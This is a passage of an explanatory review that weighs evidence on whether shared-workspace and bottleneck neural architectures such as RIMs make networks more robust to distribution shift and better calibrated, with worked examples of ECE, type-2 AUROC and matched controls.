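# Do shared-workspace and bottleneck architectures make neural networks more robust and better calibrated?

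## Workspaces, bottlenecks and how reliability is measured

A shared-workspace network is a neural network whose parts exchange information through a small common memory instead of directly with one another. Each part, called a module or specialist, has its own internal state or its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so it can handle a different task from the others. The common memory is a bottleneck, meaning a channel of limited capacity that information must pass through. The standard transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, has no such channel built in, so each position in a text can draw directly on every earlier one.

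Supporters of the workspace design expect it to make networks more reliable. VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, predicted gains especially on inputs unlike the training data. Sceptics reply that large-scale training delivers the same benefits without special structure, or that a narrow channel adds another point of failure. "Reliable" covers several quantities, and a network can score well on one and badly on another, so the terms need defining before the evidence can be interpreted.

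### Global workspace theory

The shared-workspace design comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later developed a version in terms of neurons. The theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that these share one small store. Contents compete to enter the store, and attention selects which get in. The store then broadcasts them to all the processes, which can use them for speech, planning or movement. According to the theory, a person is conscious of whatever is in the store at that moment. Engineers can use the design without taking a position on consciousness.

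Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, illustrate the shared workspace with driving. One specialist tracks the car's position in its lane and another adjusts the steering. When a child appears on the street, a third specialist raises an alert, which wins access to the workspace and takes priority over routine driving. They explain that the theory limits write access to keep the shared contents coherent.

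He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, break the theory into four commitments: specialised processors, competition for limited shared access, global broadcast, and use of the broadcast content by the modules that receive it. An engineer can build in the first three, but whether the modules use the broadcast content depends on training. Workspace-like functions can also appear without being built in. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, found such functions in models that handle images and text. Concepts were readable from the models' internal states, the question changed which concepts stood out, and altering them could redirect later answers.

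### Key-value attention

Most of these networks do their selecting with key-value attention, the operation at the heart of the transformer. Every possible source of information supplies two vectors (lists of numbers): a key, which indicates what kind of content the source holds, and a value, which is the content. The receiving end supplies a query, a vector that indicates what it needs. The network scores each key against the query, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and averages the values under those weights:

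$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and each query or key has $d$ entries. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d$.

If a query gives three sources scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two thirds of the result comes from the best match. In these systems, "competition" means only that raising one source's score lowers the other sources' weights. Designers who want stronger competition keep only the few highest scores. A shared workspace uses the weighting operation twice, once when the modules write to the memory and once when they read from it.

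### Three kinds of bottleneck

Researchers apply the word "bottleneck" to at least three devices, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to another.

A shared memory with few places limits how many items can circulate at once. Goyal and colleagues keep the number of places roughly constant however many modules the network has, and compare this limit with that of human working memory, which they put at fewer than ten items. The agent in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) is a small program that learns by trial and reward. Its workspace has four places by default, each holding 16 numbers.

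Object slots limit how many pieces a network can divide a scene into. A slot is one vector in a small set, meant to hold one object. In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced a procedure in which slots compete for image features until each slot describes a part of the scene. They trained with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects. The slots are interchangeable, so any slot can take any type of object. The slots go straight to a decoder that redraws the picture or to a classifier that lists the objects' properties, so the design needs no broadcast.

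A compressed code limits the amount of information itself, and a network can have one without having modules at all. Alemi and Fischer (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, start from a constrained problem. The network turns an input $X$ into a code $Z$ that should predict a target $Y$:

$$\max\; I(Z;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(X;Z)\le I_c$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and $I_c$ is its upper limit. The encoding includes random noise that obscures fine distinctions but not coarse ones, so training has to use the limited capacity for information that predicts the target. A discretised code limits information differently, by replacing each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook. One choice from a 512-entry codebook carries at most 9 bits. *Variational Information Bottleneck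 on Vector Quantized Autoencoders* (2018) combines the limit on mutual information with a codebook.

A workspace with few slots can still hold a lot of information, because each slot may hold hundreds of numbers. In VanRullen and Kanai's proposal, the shared space is about as wide as a single module's representation, possibly wider, and is narrow only compared with all the modules combined. The argument that a bottleneck has to discard noise therefore applies more directly to a compressed code than to a high-capacity workspace.

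### Distribution shift and the robustness gap

Standard learning theory assumes that a model's training data and the data it is later used on come from the same distribution. Goyal and Bengio (2020) point out in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* that, without this assumption, we can conclude nothing about performance on the new data unless we assume something else about how the two distributions are related. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift, and data beyond the training range are called out of distribution. Shifts can be synthetic, as when an experimenter adds blur or noise to existing photographs, or natural, as when a model is tested on new, unmodified photographs from different sources.

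Robustness is how little performance falls under a stated shift or a stated amount of noise. The simplest measure is the robustness gap:

$$\text{gap}=\text{accuracy on familiar data}-\text{accuracy on shifted data}$$

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give an example in which the gap and the raw score rank two models differently. One model falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and another from 0.90 to 0.76. The first is more robust because its gap is 5 points rather than 14, but the second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data. Some authors divide instead of subtracting. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) reports the fraction of accuracy that remains after the shift, which would be 94% for the first model and 84% for the second.

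Models that are more accurate on a standard test also tend to be more accurate on a shifted one, so Taori and colleagues separated this general improvement from robustness. They plotted the shifted accuracy of ordinary image classifiers against their standard accuracy, fitted a line, and defined a model's effective robustness as its distance above that line. A new design counts as more robust only if its shifted accuracy is higher than its standard accuracy predicts.

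Even this measure can be misleading. Networks trained to resist adversarial images (images with tiny changes chosen to cause errors) scored on average 6.7 points above the line in one of the paper's tests on video frames. But the ResNet-50 networks among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without the special training. A small gap between accuracy on the original and shifted frames is useful only if both accuracies remain high.

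### Consistency

A system is consistent if its outputs agree when it receives the same content by different routes or in different forms. It is inconsistent if it names one animal from a photograph and another from a description of the same photograph. A classifier is also inconsistent if it changes its label between neighbouring video frames that people can hardly tell apart, a failure Taori and colleagues test for.

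Cycle-consistency, which is central to VanRullen and Kanai's proposal, serves as both a training goal and a measurement. A network translates content from one form to another and back, and training penalises any difference from the original. This doesn't require matched pairs, such as images with captions, but without them a network can be consistent and still wrong. For example, a translator that swaps "cat" and "dog" in both directions returns every sentence intact but gets both words wrong on the way. Consistency therefore proves little unless it is reported with an accuracy figure.

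### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ groups (bins) of similar confidence and averages the mismatch, weighted by group size:

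$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the $m$-th group, $\text{acc}$ its share of right answers and $\text{conf}$ its average confidence. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80% are right, and 40 at confidence 0.6, of which 65% are right. Then

$$\text{ECE}=0.6\times|0.80-0.90|+0.4\times|0.65-0.60|=0.06+0.02=0.08$$

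The model is overconfident in the larger group and underconfident in the smaller. Because ECE uses absolute values, these errors don't cancel between groups, but errors can still cancel within a group. If all 100 predictions go into a single bin, average confidence is 0.78, accuracy is 0.74, and the ECE drops to 0.04, even though the model hasn't changed. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that binning can hide miscalibration in this way. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that on easy tasks a model can get a low ECE by being highly confident about everything. An ECE therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the model's accuracy and how its predictions were binned.

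### Type-2 AUROC

A user deciding which answers to double-check needs the model to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Type-2 AUROC measures this as the chance that the model is more confident on a randomly chosen right answer than on a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every threshold. "Type-2" means that the judgement is about one's own answer rather than about the world.

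The model in the ECE example has 74 right answers, 48 of them at the higher confidence, and 26 wrong ones, 12 of them at the higher confidence. That makes 1,924 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 672 pairs and ties in 940, so the type-2 AUROC is (672 + 470) / 1,924, or 0.59. Now change the confidence values but keep their order:

| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Type-2 AUROC |
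|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 and 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it can stay the same while the ECE goes from perfect to terrible. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) describe the extreme case of a model that gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one, which makes its ranking perfect but its calibration very poor. The opposite can also happen. If a model gets 74 of 100 answers right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.74, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is only 0.5.

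This matters for claims about architecture because poor calibration is often easy to fix. Guo and colleagues showed that temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw output scores by one number fitted on held-out data, removes much of the calibration error without changing any answer. With more than two classes, it can reorder a few confidences, so AUROC may change slightly. A new architecture that lowers ECE may therefore improve calibration no more than temperature scaling would.

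Accuracy confounds type-2 AUROC. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain that the same person will seem to judge their own answers better on an easy task than on a hard one. At the extreme, someone guessing at random has no way to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Fleming and Lau recommend measuring how much of the evidence available for the answer also informed the confidence rating. When a study reports only AUROC, comparisons are safest between models of similar accuracy.

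### Matched controls

Suppose a network with a workspace beats an ordinary one by five points on shifted data. The workspace may be the cause, but the winning network may also have more weights, more training data, or better pretrained features (the outputs of a large model trained beforehand). A matched control is a comparison model with the same data, features and size that lacks only the structure being tested. If the workspace network still beats a matched control over repeated training runs, differences in size, data and features can't explain that gain.

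Comparing models with different architectures can greatly distort the measured effect of a training method. *VanillaBench* (2026) measured how much ordinary accuracy image classifiers lose when they are trained to resist adversarial changes. On one standard test, the loss was 12.01 points compared with the best ordinary model, but 7.59 points compared with ordinary models of the same architecture. Over a third of the apparent loss therefore came from comparing different architectures.

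Matching models for comparison is hard because two designs with equal numbers of weights may need very different amounts of computation. The language model in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) compresses every four token representations into one. Each block that works on the compressed sequence has about as many weights as a standard block but does about a quarter of the computation. The paper therefore compares the model with one baseline of equal size and another of equal computation.

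Comparisons also need to account for the amount of training data. Goyal and Bengio describe built-in structure as "training data in disguise", since a good structural assumption can replace many examples, and its advantage may shrink when examples are plentiful. A workspace that helps on a small dataset could therefore be useless on a large one. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues pretrained one type of image classifier on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECE of a small version was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. The amount of pretraining data evidently did not explain why some families of models were better calibrated than others, and they suggested architecture as a major cause. This argument by elimination is weaker evidence than a matched control, because the families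 also differed in training.

Experiments also need a control that separates the effect of a workspace from the effect of a bottleneck in general. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* includes an agent with a narrow internal layer but no workspace, to check whether any bottleneck would produce the same resistance to noise.

Switching off the workspace in a trained network cannot replace these comparisons. When He and Wu did so in their own small language model, accuracy on questions that needed two modules fell by 69 to 78 points. They had split the facts between modules and made the workspace the only route between them, so the drop shows that the model depended on the workspace. It does not show whether a network without the split would have done just as well.

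They also devised a test of what the channel carries. In one input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is at the hospital. In a second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They copy the workspace message from the second input into the network's run on the first and ask where the football is. An answer of "room" means that the receiving module did not use the message, "kitchen" means that it passed on a finished answer, and "hospital" means that it combined the message with its own information about where Bill is. Among the trained workspace networks they tested, one left its broadcast nearly unused. Two others differed only in their training data, but one passed on finished answers and the other combined the message with local information. A gain or a failure in one trained workspace network may therefore reflect its training data as much as its architecture, so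 a fair test of the architecture has to repeat the matched comparison on more than one dataset.

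## The case for building a shared workspace into the network

Supporters of the workspace design base their case for the network's structure on the structure of the world. Goyal and Bengio begin with the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm generalises well on every kind of data. To cope with new inputs, an algorithm must favour some solutions over others, a preference they call an inductive bias. They consider larger datasets and more computing power "important but insufficient" for human-like flexibility, and they propose further biases modelled on conscious thought.

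### The premises

The argument depends on three assumptions about the world. The first is that it consists of parts that interact only occasionally. Two bouncing balls follow separate paths until they collide, so a network can usually predict one ball's path from that ball alone. The second is that few parts matter at any moment, as when a driver watches one child and ignores the rest of the street. The third is that known parts appear in new combinations, so that a network trained on scenes with four balls can apply what it has learned to a scene with eight.

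If this is true, many distribution shifts should be local. Goyal and Bengio assume that a change in the data usually comes from a change in only a few causes. They contrast $E=mc^2$, which stays true when other things change, with an equation that sets each period's GDP 5% above the last, which fails when the economy changes. A network whose modules match separate causes could adjust one module and keep the rest. Without such modules, the same adjustment might disrupt much of what the network has learned.

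Even if the premises are right, modular structure should help with some shifts much more than with others, because a change in one cause is not always local to one module. A heavier ball ideally affects only one module. A dirty camera lens is also a change in one cause, but it alters the input of every module that uses images. Goyal and Bengio also describe how to combine their proposed biases in one system as largely an open question.

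Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, turned the premise that few things matter at once into a constraint on what a network learns. A prior is an assumption that a learner starts with, in this case that a handful of abstract variables is often enough for a true or useful statement about the world. The proposal uses two recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a state forward:

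$$h_t=F(s_t,h_{t-1}),\qquad c_t=C(h_t,c_{t-1},z_t)$$

The network $F$ turns the observation $s_t$ into a large state $h_t$, which holds everything the system currently represents. The network $C$ uses attention to select a few elements of $h_t$ and combine them into a small vector $c_t$, called the conscious state. The random input $z_t$ varies the selection. A verifier network then computes a score $V(h_t,c_{t-k})$ for how well a selection made $k$ steps earlier agrees with the present state.

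One of Bengio's examples is a pile of blocks that may fall on or off a table. Predicting every pixel of the outcome is extremely difficult, but predicting which side of the edge the blocks land on can be easy. A few elements of the large state $h_t$ can support such a prediction only if the state holds the relevant facts in separate elements. Training would therefore reorganise $h_t$ as well as select from it. This reorganisation is the main benefit Bengio hoped for, and it is distinct from filtering out noise.

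Bengio also warned that if attention is trained only to make accurate predictions, it will select useless facts that are easy to predict. He suggested training it on the rewards from the agent's tasks instead, but left the question open. The paper proposes toy experiments but doesn't report any, so it provides no evidence about robustness, only a hypothesis about representations.

VanRullen and Kanai predict greater robustness for a different reason. Their modules are networks trained separately on different senses or tasks, and the workspace translates among them. Given an image of a tiger, the workspace automatically forms the matching word and perhaps a plan to run. They call this linking of representations grounding, and they expect it to improve every connected module, especially on out-of-distribution inputs and under adversarial attack.

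They do not explain why grounding should have this effect. One plausible reason is redundancy, since a tiny change to the pixels may fool an image classifier but does not change the accompanying sound or caption. This redundancy does not depend on the workspace being small. In their design, the limited width forces the system to prioritise among competing inputs. Their prediction therefore concerns systems that join several kinds of data, such as images and text, and an experiment with a workspace inside a single image network can't confirm or refute it.

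### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) built the premise of sparse interaction into a network they could train and test. In an ordinary recurrent network, every unit can influence every other unit at the next step. If the data come from $k$ unrelated processes of equal size, the network keeps them separate only if a fraction $(k-1)/k$ of those connections are exactly zero. With 600 units and six processes, that means 300,000 of 360,000 connections. An ordinary network has to learn all these zeros from limited data, whereas a network of six separate modules starts with them.

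Each time step of a Recurrent Independent Mechanisms network, or RIMs, has four stages:

1. Each module forms a query from its own state and scores it against the current input and against a "null" input of zeros.
2. The network activates a fixed number of modules, those that put the least weight on the null input.
3. Each active module updates its state with its own weights. Inactive modules keep their states unchanged.
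4. The active modules read from all the modules, active or not, through key-value attention.

If $\tilde h_k$ is the state of active module $k$ after the third stage, the fourth stage gives

$$h_k^{\text{new}}=\tilde h_k+\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_kK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

where $q_k$ is the module's query and the rows of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values of all the modules. The design has competition, but the modules compete to receive input rather than to write to a common memory. There is no shared workspace yet, and messages pass directly from one module to another.

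The copying test measures whether a network can retain information through irrelevant input. The network receives ten digits, then a stretch of blanks, and must then reproduce the digits. Goyal and colleagues trained networks with 50 blanks and tested them with 200. The prediction error (cross-entropy, which is zero for perfect, fully confident predictions) stayed at 0.00 for RIMs. It rose from 0.00 to 3.56 for an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, with the same number of units, and to 0.54 for a transformer.

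For a harder version, they fed images of handwritten digits to the networks pixel by pixel. They trained on images of 14 × 14 pixels and tested on larger ones, where the empty stretches between strokes are longer. The accuracies, in per cent, are averages over three runs:

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIMs, 4 of 6 modules active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| RIMs, 5 of 6 active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
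| RIMs, all 6 active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM, 600 units | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

With four active modules, RIMs beat the transformer by 22 points on 19 × 19 images, but with five they do worse than both the transformer and the LSTM. The number of active modules therefore matters as much as the choice of architecture. The size of the differences at 19 × 19 can't be predicted from the accuracies at 16 × 16, so someone who had to fix the number before seeing the larger images could easily have picked a bad one. Even the best version gets most of the 24 × 24 images wrong.

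The test closest to a matched control uses a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah. The networks learned to imitate an expert from images, and the experimenters then disturbed the robot's joints in ways not included in training. The LSTM's reward fell from 5,400 to 2,500, so it kept 46%. RIMs with three of six modules active fell from 5,300 to 3,800 and kept 72%. With all six active, they fell from 5,500 to 2,700 and kept 49%, hardly better than the LSTM. Both versions of RIMs have the same modules, so the gain seems to come from leaving some of them inactive, not just from dividing the network into modules. This fits the reasoning behind the design, that a module keeps its state intact when it ignores a disturbance.

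The ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) on the copying task gave mixed results. Without communication between modules, most versions failed even at the training length. Without competition for the input, versions with two to six modules had errors of 0.7 to 2.9 on the long sequences. But a version with one module, which could attend only to itself, had an error of 0.2, compared with 3.56 for the LSTM. It achieved most of the improvement without specialists or communication between them, so some of the robustness on this task must come from the attention mechanism itself.

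Goyal and colleagues also tried several other shifts:

- They trained on videos of four bouncing balls and tested on six to eight, and also did the reverse. RIMs predicted the motion better than an LSTM in both directions. Doubling the LSTM from 256 to 512 units hardly changed the difference, which makes capacity an unlikely explanation.
- In a simulated world where an agent must fetch a particular object, they added unfamiliar distracting objects at test time. RIMs no longer succeeded every time, as they had with familiar distractors, but they still did much better than the LSTM.
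- They trained translation systems on European Parliament text and news, then tested them on transcribed talks. RIMs scored 23.71 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 21.32 for an LSTM of similar size and 22.89 for a transformer.

On the translation test, which is a natural shift, the lead over the transformer was less than a point. The big advantages came from synthetic tasks whose structure matches the premises, with long empty stretches or objects that move independently. The supporters' theory predicts this, since a bias helps when the data fit it. It is harder to tell from these experiments how much real-world data fits the bias as closely.

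### How the shared workspace works

In the 2021 paper on shared workspaces, Goyal and colleagues replaced the direct messages between modules in RIMs with a shared memory. They argue that modules that communicate in pairs must learn to do so pair by pair, so two modules that rarely interacted in training may coordinate badly in an unfamiliar situation. If every message has to go through one memory, all modules must learn to write and read in a common format. Their example is an unexpected thud under the wheels of a car. No specialist module has encountered the sound before, but a module that only signals "something new" could still use the workspace to override the normal driving routine.

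The memory $M$ has a few rows, called slots. Each processing step begins by forming the module states, which are the rows of a matrix $R$. In a transformer each position in the input plays the part of a module, and in RIMs each recurrent module does. The slots then supply the queries, and the modules supply the keys and values:

$$\hat M=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(MW^q)(RW^e)^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)RW^v$$

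The matrices $W^q$, $W^e$ and $W^v$ are learned. Because the queries come from the slots, a slot's current contents affect what is written to it next. The softmax runs over the modules, so they compete for a share of each slot. In soft competition every module gets some share, while in top-k competition only the $k$ highest-scoring modules can write.

Two gates, with trained values between 0 and 1, decide how much new content enters a slot and how much old content stays:

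$$M^{\text{new}}=I\odot\tanh(\hat M)+F\odot M$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. In the broadcast step the roles reverse. Each module $k$ forms a query from its state $h_k$, compares it with every updated slot $m_j$, and adds the weighted contents to its state:

$$h_k\leftarrow h_k+\sum_j s_{kj}\,m_jU^v,\qquad s_{kj}=\text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(h_kU^q)(m_jU^e)^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

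The matrices $U^q$, $U^e$ and $U^v$ are a second set of trained weights. Finally, each module updates its state, using a recurrent unit in RIMs or a feedforward layer in a transformer.

Take one slot that holds a single number, currently 0.4, and three modules with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose they offer the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Soft competition gives

$$0.67\times0.1+0.24\times0.2+0.09\times0.6\approx0.17$$

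With both gates at 0.5, the slot's new value is $0.5\times\tanh(0.17)+0.5\times0.4\approx0.28$. Under top-2 competition, the remaining weights are 0.73 and 0.27, the written value is about 0.13, and the slot ends at about 0.26. If the memory has only this slot, every module gives it a weight of 1 in the broadcast step and receives the same content. With more slots, each module can draw mainly on the slots that match its query.

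The example also shows a weakness of soft competition. The module with the lowest score has a weight of only 9%, but it contributes almost a third of the written value because its output is large. A low score reduces a module's influence without removing it. Top-k competition removes the influence of the losing modules, but it also discards any useful information in their outputs.

The workspace also changes how much computation the network needs. If $n$ modules communicate in pairs, the network computes $n^2$ attention scores at each step. With $m$ slots, it computes about $nm$ scores for writing and $nm$ for reading, so the total grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $n^2$ as long as $m$ stays fixed. In one of the tasks, the network divides an image into 256 patches and has eight slots, which reduces the number of scores from 65,536 to 4,096. Text generation is harder because a common memory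 would leak later words to earlier positions. Goyal and colleagues suggest keeping a separate version of the workspace for each position.

### Results with the shared workspace

CATER tests object tracking with videos of objects moving on a 6 × 6 grid. The network must predict which square holds a particular object at the end, even if another object has covered it. A transformer with a soft-competition workspace was correct in 71.33% of cases (±0.34), compared with 70.83% (±0.44) for a plain transformer, but the ranges overlap. With five guesses allowed, the workspace version scored 88.3%, and a transformer with separate weights for each layer but no workspace scored 88.33%.

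CATER is also a poor test of a bottleneck. The experimenters compressed each video into ten input positions and gave the workspace eight slots, which restricts communication only slightly. The network also computes about 160 attention scores, whereas direct communication would need 100. A tiny difference in accuracy under these conditions is weak evidence for or against narrow channels.

The bouncing-balls experiment varied the width of the channel directly. The baseline, SCOFF, is a modular network whose modules communicate in pairs. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well the network assigns different balls to different modules, with 1 for a perfect separation and about 0 for a random one. The last column gives the average squared prediction error.

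| Memory slots | ARI | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

At its best the workspace more than triples the separation score and cuts the error by over half, the largest improvement in the paper's tables. But two slots are worse than no workspace, and going from eight slots to ten loses nearly the whole gain. Goyal and colleagues take the drop at ten as support for limiting the channel, and it does count against the idea that the workspace helps just by adding memory. Because the useful range is narrow, a designer would have to tune the number of slots on data like those the network will later process. If a shift in the data changed how many objects interact, the best number of slots might change too, and the experiment doesn't test for that.

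Two ablations in the appendix examine why the workspace helps, using Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of questions about simple coloured shapes, such as which shape is closest to the red one. Writing and then reading gives the network two rounds of attention instead of one, so Goyal and colleagues tested whether the extra round explains the benefit. They built a transformer that applies ordinary attention twice in every layer, and it did significantly worse than the workspace version. Erasing the workspace at each layer made learning much slower, which suggests that carrying content forward also matters. A version with both a workspace and direct attention did worse than the workspace alone. This is the best evidence here that removing direct attention has some benefit, though the test questions were similar to those in training.

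The workspace versions also learned faster than other transformers when trained to recognise equilateral triangles and to answer the Sort-of-CLEVR questions. On images of four handwritten digits side by side, adding a workspace to a modular transformer lowered its prediction error from 0.000050 to 0.000042, and each module handled a more distinct part of the image. A workspace also improved the same kind of modular transformer at language modelling, where it had done poorly without one. The language experiment did not include an ordinary transformer for comparison, so it may only show that the workspace repairs a problem the modules created.

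None of these tests uses a different kind of data for testing than for training. The closest to such a shift is a test of predicting ball movements over many frames. A network trained to predict the next frame sees ten real frames and then predicts 35 more, with its own errors feeding back into its input. The workspace version predicted these later frames better than RIMs did, and its advantage grew with the length of the prediction and the number of balls.

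The Atari experiment does involve a change of data. Goyal and colleagues trained RIMs with and without a workspace on one video game, then on another, for 36 pairs of games. The median ratio of the workspace version's score to that of plain RIMs was 1.13 on the first game and 1.11 on the second. Both networks have modules, so this comparison isolates the effect of how the modules communicate better than a comparison with an LSTM would. But each network trained on the second game for 10 million steps before the final comparison. The result is useful evidence about learning a new task after an old one, but it doesn't show how the networks handle unfamiliar inputs without retraining. And since the two ratios are so similar, the workspace version may just be somewhat better at playing the games, whether or not it transfers knowledge better.

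The direct evidence for robustness in this line of work thus comes mainly from the 2019 work on RIMs, whose modules had no shared workspace. The 2021 experiments show that a workspace can improve a modular network on familiar data and help it learn a second game. Goyal and colleagues did not test calibration. Their main text reports accuracies, prediction errors, separation scores and game scores, but no measure of how well the network's confidence matches its accuracy.

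### Later versions

In *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) tested the premise that known parts can combine in new ways. Their network adds two numbers and gives the last digit of the sum. Its workspace holds only ten numbers, one for each possible digit. One module takes in a digit, a second adds one to the digit in the workspace, and a third gives the answer. To add four, a small controller must open the input module once, the "add one" module four times and then the output module.

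They left some of the numbers to be added out of training and tested the networks on those. In one condition, the networks learned to add any number from 1 to 7 and then had to add 9. The workspace network did significantly better than an LSTM and a transformer in every condition except training on 1–7 and testing on 8, and it had fewer parameters. The LSTM and the transformer did worse the further the test went beyond the training range. Their internal states hardly changed over time, which suggests that they had memorised answers. The workspace network took longer to become confident when it had more to add, so it had evidently learned to count.

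This is a clean demonstration of recombination, but the comparison isn't fair to the other networks. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen designed all three modules by hand, including the one that adds 1, and trained only the controller, while the LSTM and the transformer had to learn arithmetic from examples. In a second version, which used images of handwritten digits, the "add one" module learned its operation from scratch and the whole network reached 90% accuracy, but they didn't test that version on unseen numbers. So the result shows how well a workspace can generalise once it has the right modules, but not whether training would find those modules.

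*MANAR* (Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits, 2026) applies the idea to larger general-purpose networks. It replaces the transformer's unrestricted communication with a central workspace built around a trained memory of abstract concepts. Its layer generalises standard attention, so it is closer to current language models than RIMs are.

Experiments by He and Wu on trained workspace networks support part of the theory. When the researchers copied in a message naming a different person, the receiving module looked up that person's record in its own memory. Restoring only the module's original lookup queries brought back the original answer in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. The message worked as a pointer to knowledge that the receiver already had, which is close to what supporters mean by recombining known parts. In worlds with eight objects, people and places instead of the four used in training, the copied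 message still produced the recombined answer 95% of the time.

The controls give less support to the rest of the design. When He and Wu removed the competition by giving every module a fixed, equal share of the workspace, the modules still combined messages with their own knowledge. The same lookup mechanism appeared when modules sent messages directly to one another with no common memory. In the design that barely used its broadcast, one module could read all the facts, and 2,017 of 2,048 answers stayed correct with every broadcast set to zero. In eight other networks, one module could also have worked out the answer alone, but a copied message still produced the recombined answer in 97% of cases. Modules can therefore learn to rely on a workspace even when the task doesn't require one.

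## The case that training at scale supplies the structure

Sceptics of built-in structure argue that if training can teach a network to use a workspace it doesn't need, it may also lead an ordinary network to form one. They can accept the supporters' premise that the world consists of parts that recombine. In such a world, a network that learns the parts needs less capacity than one that memorises every combination, so enough varied data should push training towards learning the parts. A designer who builds the structure in has to guess its form beforehand, and a wrong guess hurts performance. In the bouncing-balls experiment, a workspace with two slots did worse than no workspace, and one with ten slots did hardly better.

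If the sceptics are right, ordinary networks should develop useful structure. Researchers have looked for it in small networks trained on artificial tasks, in image models and in large language models.

### New combinations of known parts

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who has seen zebras and purple cars can recognise a purple zebra at first sight. This ability is one of the main benefits supporters expect from modules. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) tested whether a network without modules can acquire it from more data and more units.

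They generated families of tasks from a stock of $M$ building blocks, each of them a matrix $\Theta_k$. A task mixes a few blocks to turn an input $x$ into an output:

$$f_z(x)=\Omega\,\text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{k:\,z_k\neq 0} z_k\,\Theta_k\,x\Bigr)$$

Here $z_k$ is the weight of block $k$ in the mixture, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the output matrix $\Omega$ is the same for every task. The number of tasks grows rapidly with the number of blocks. Choosing 3 blocks out of 16 gives 560 combinations, and choosing 6 out of 32 gives 906,192, without counting the different weights.

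Redhardt and colleagues used a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network in which each unit feeds every unit in the next layer. It received the input together with a description of the task. They trained it on some of the tasks and scored it on the others with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In some families of tasks, they withheld 99.9% of the tasks from training. Scores on the withheld tasks rose as the families grew, and the number of training tasks needed for a high score grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

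Larger networks also did better, given enough data, even though they can memorise more and so depend less on finding the general rule. Redhardt and colleagues offer a theorem as a partial explanation. A perceptron can approximate the whole family to within an error $\varepsilon$ using a number of units that grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}+M$, whereas memorising every task takes exponentially growing capacity. With many building blocks, the general solution therefore needs far less capacity. The theorem proves only that this solution exists, and the evidence that training finds it is experimental.

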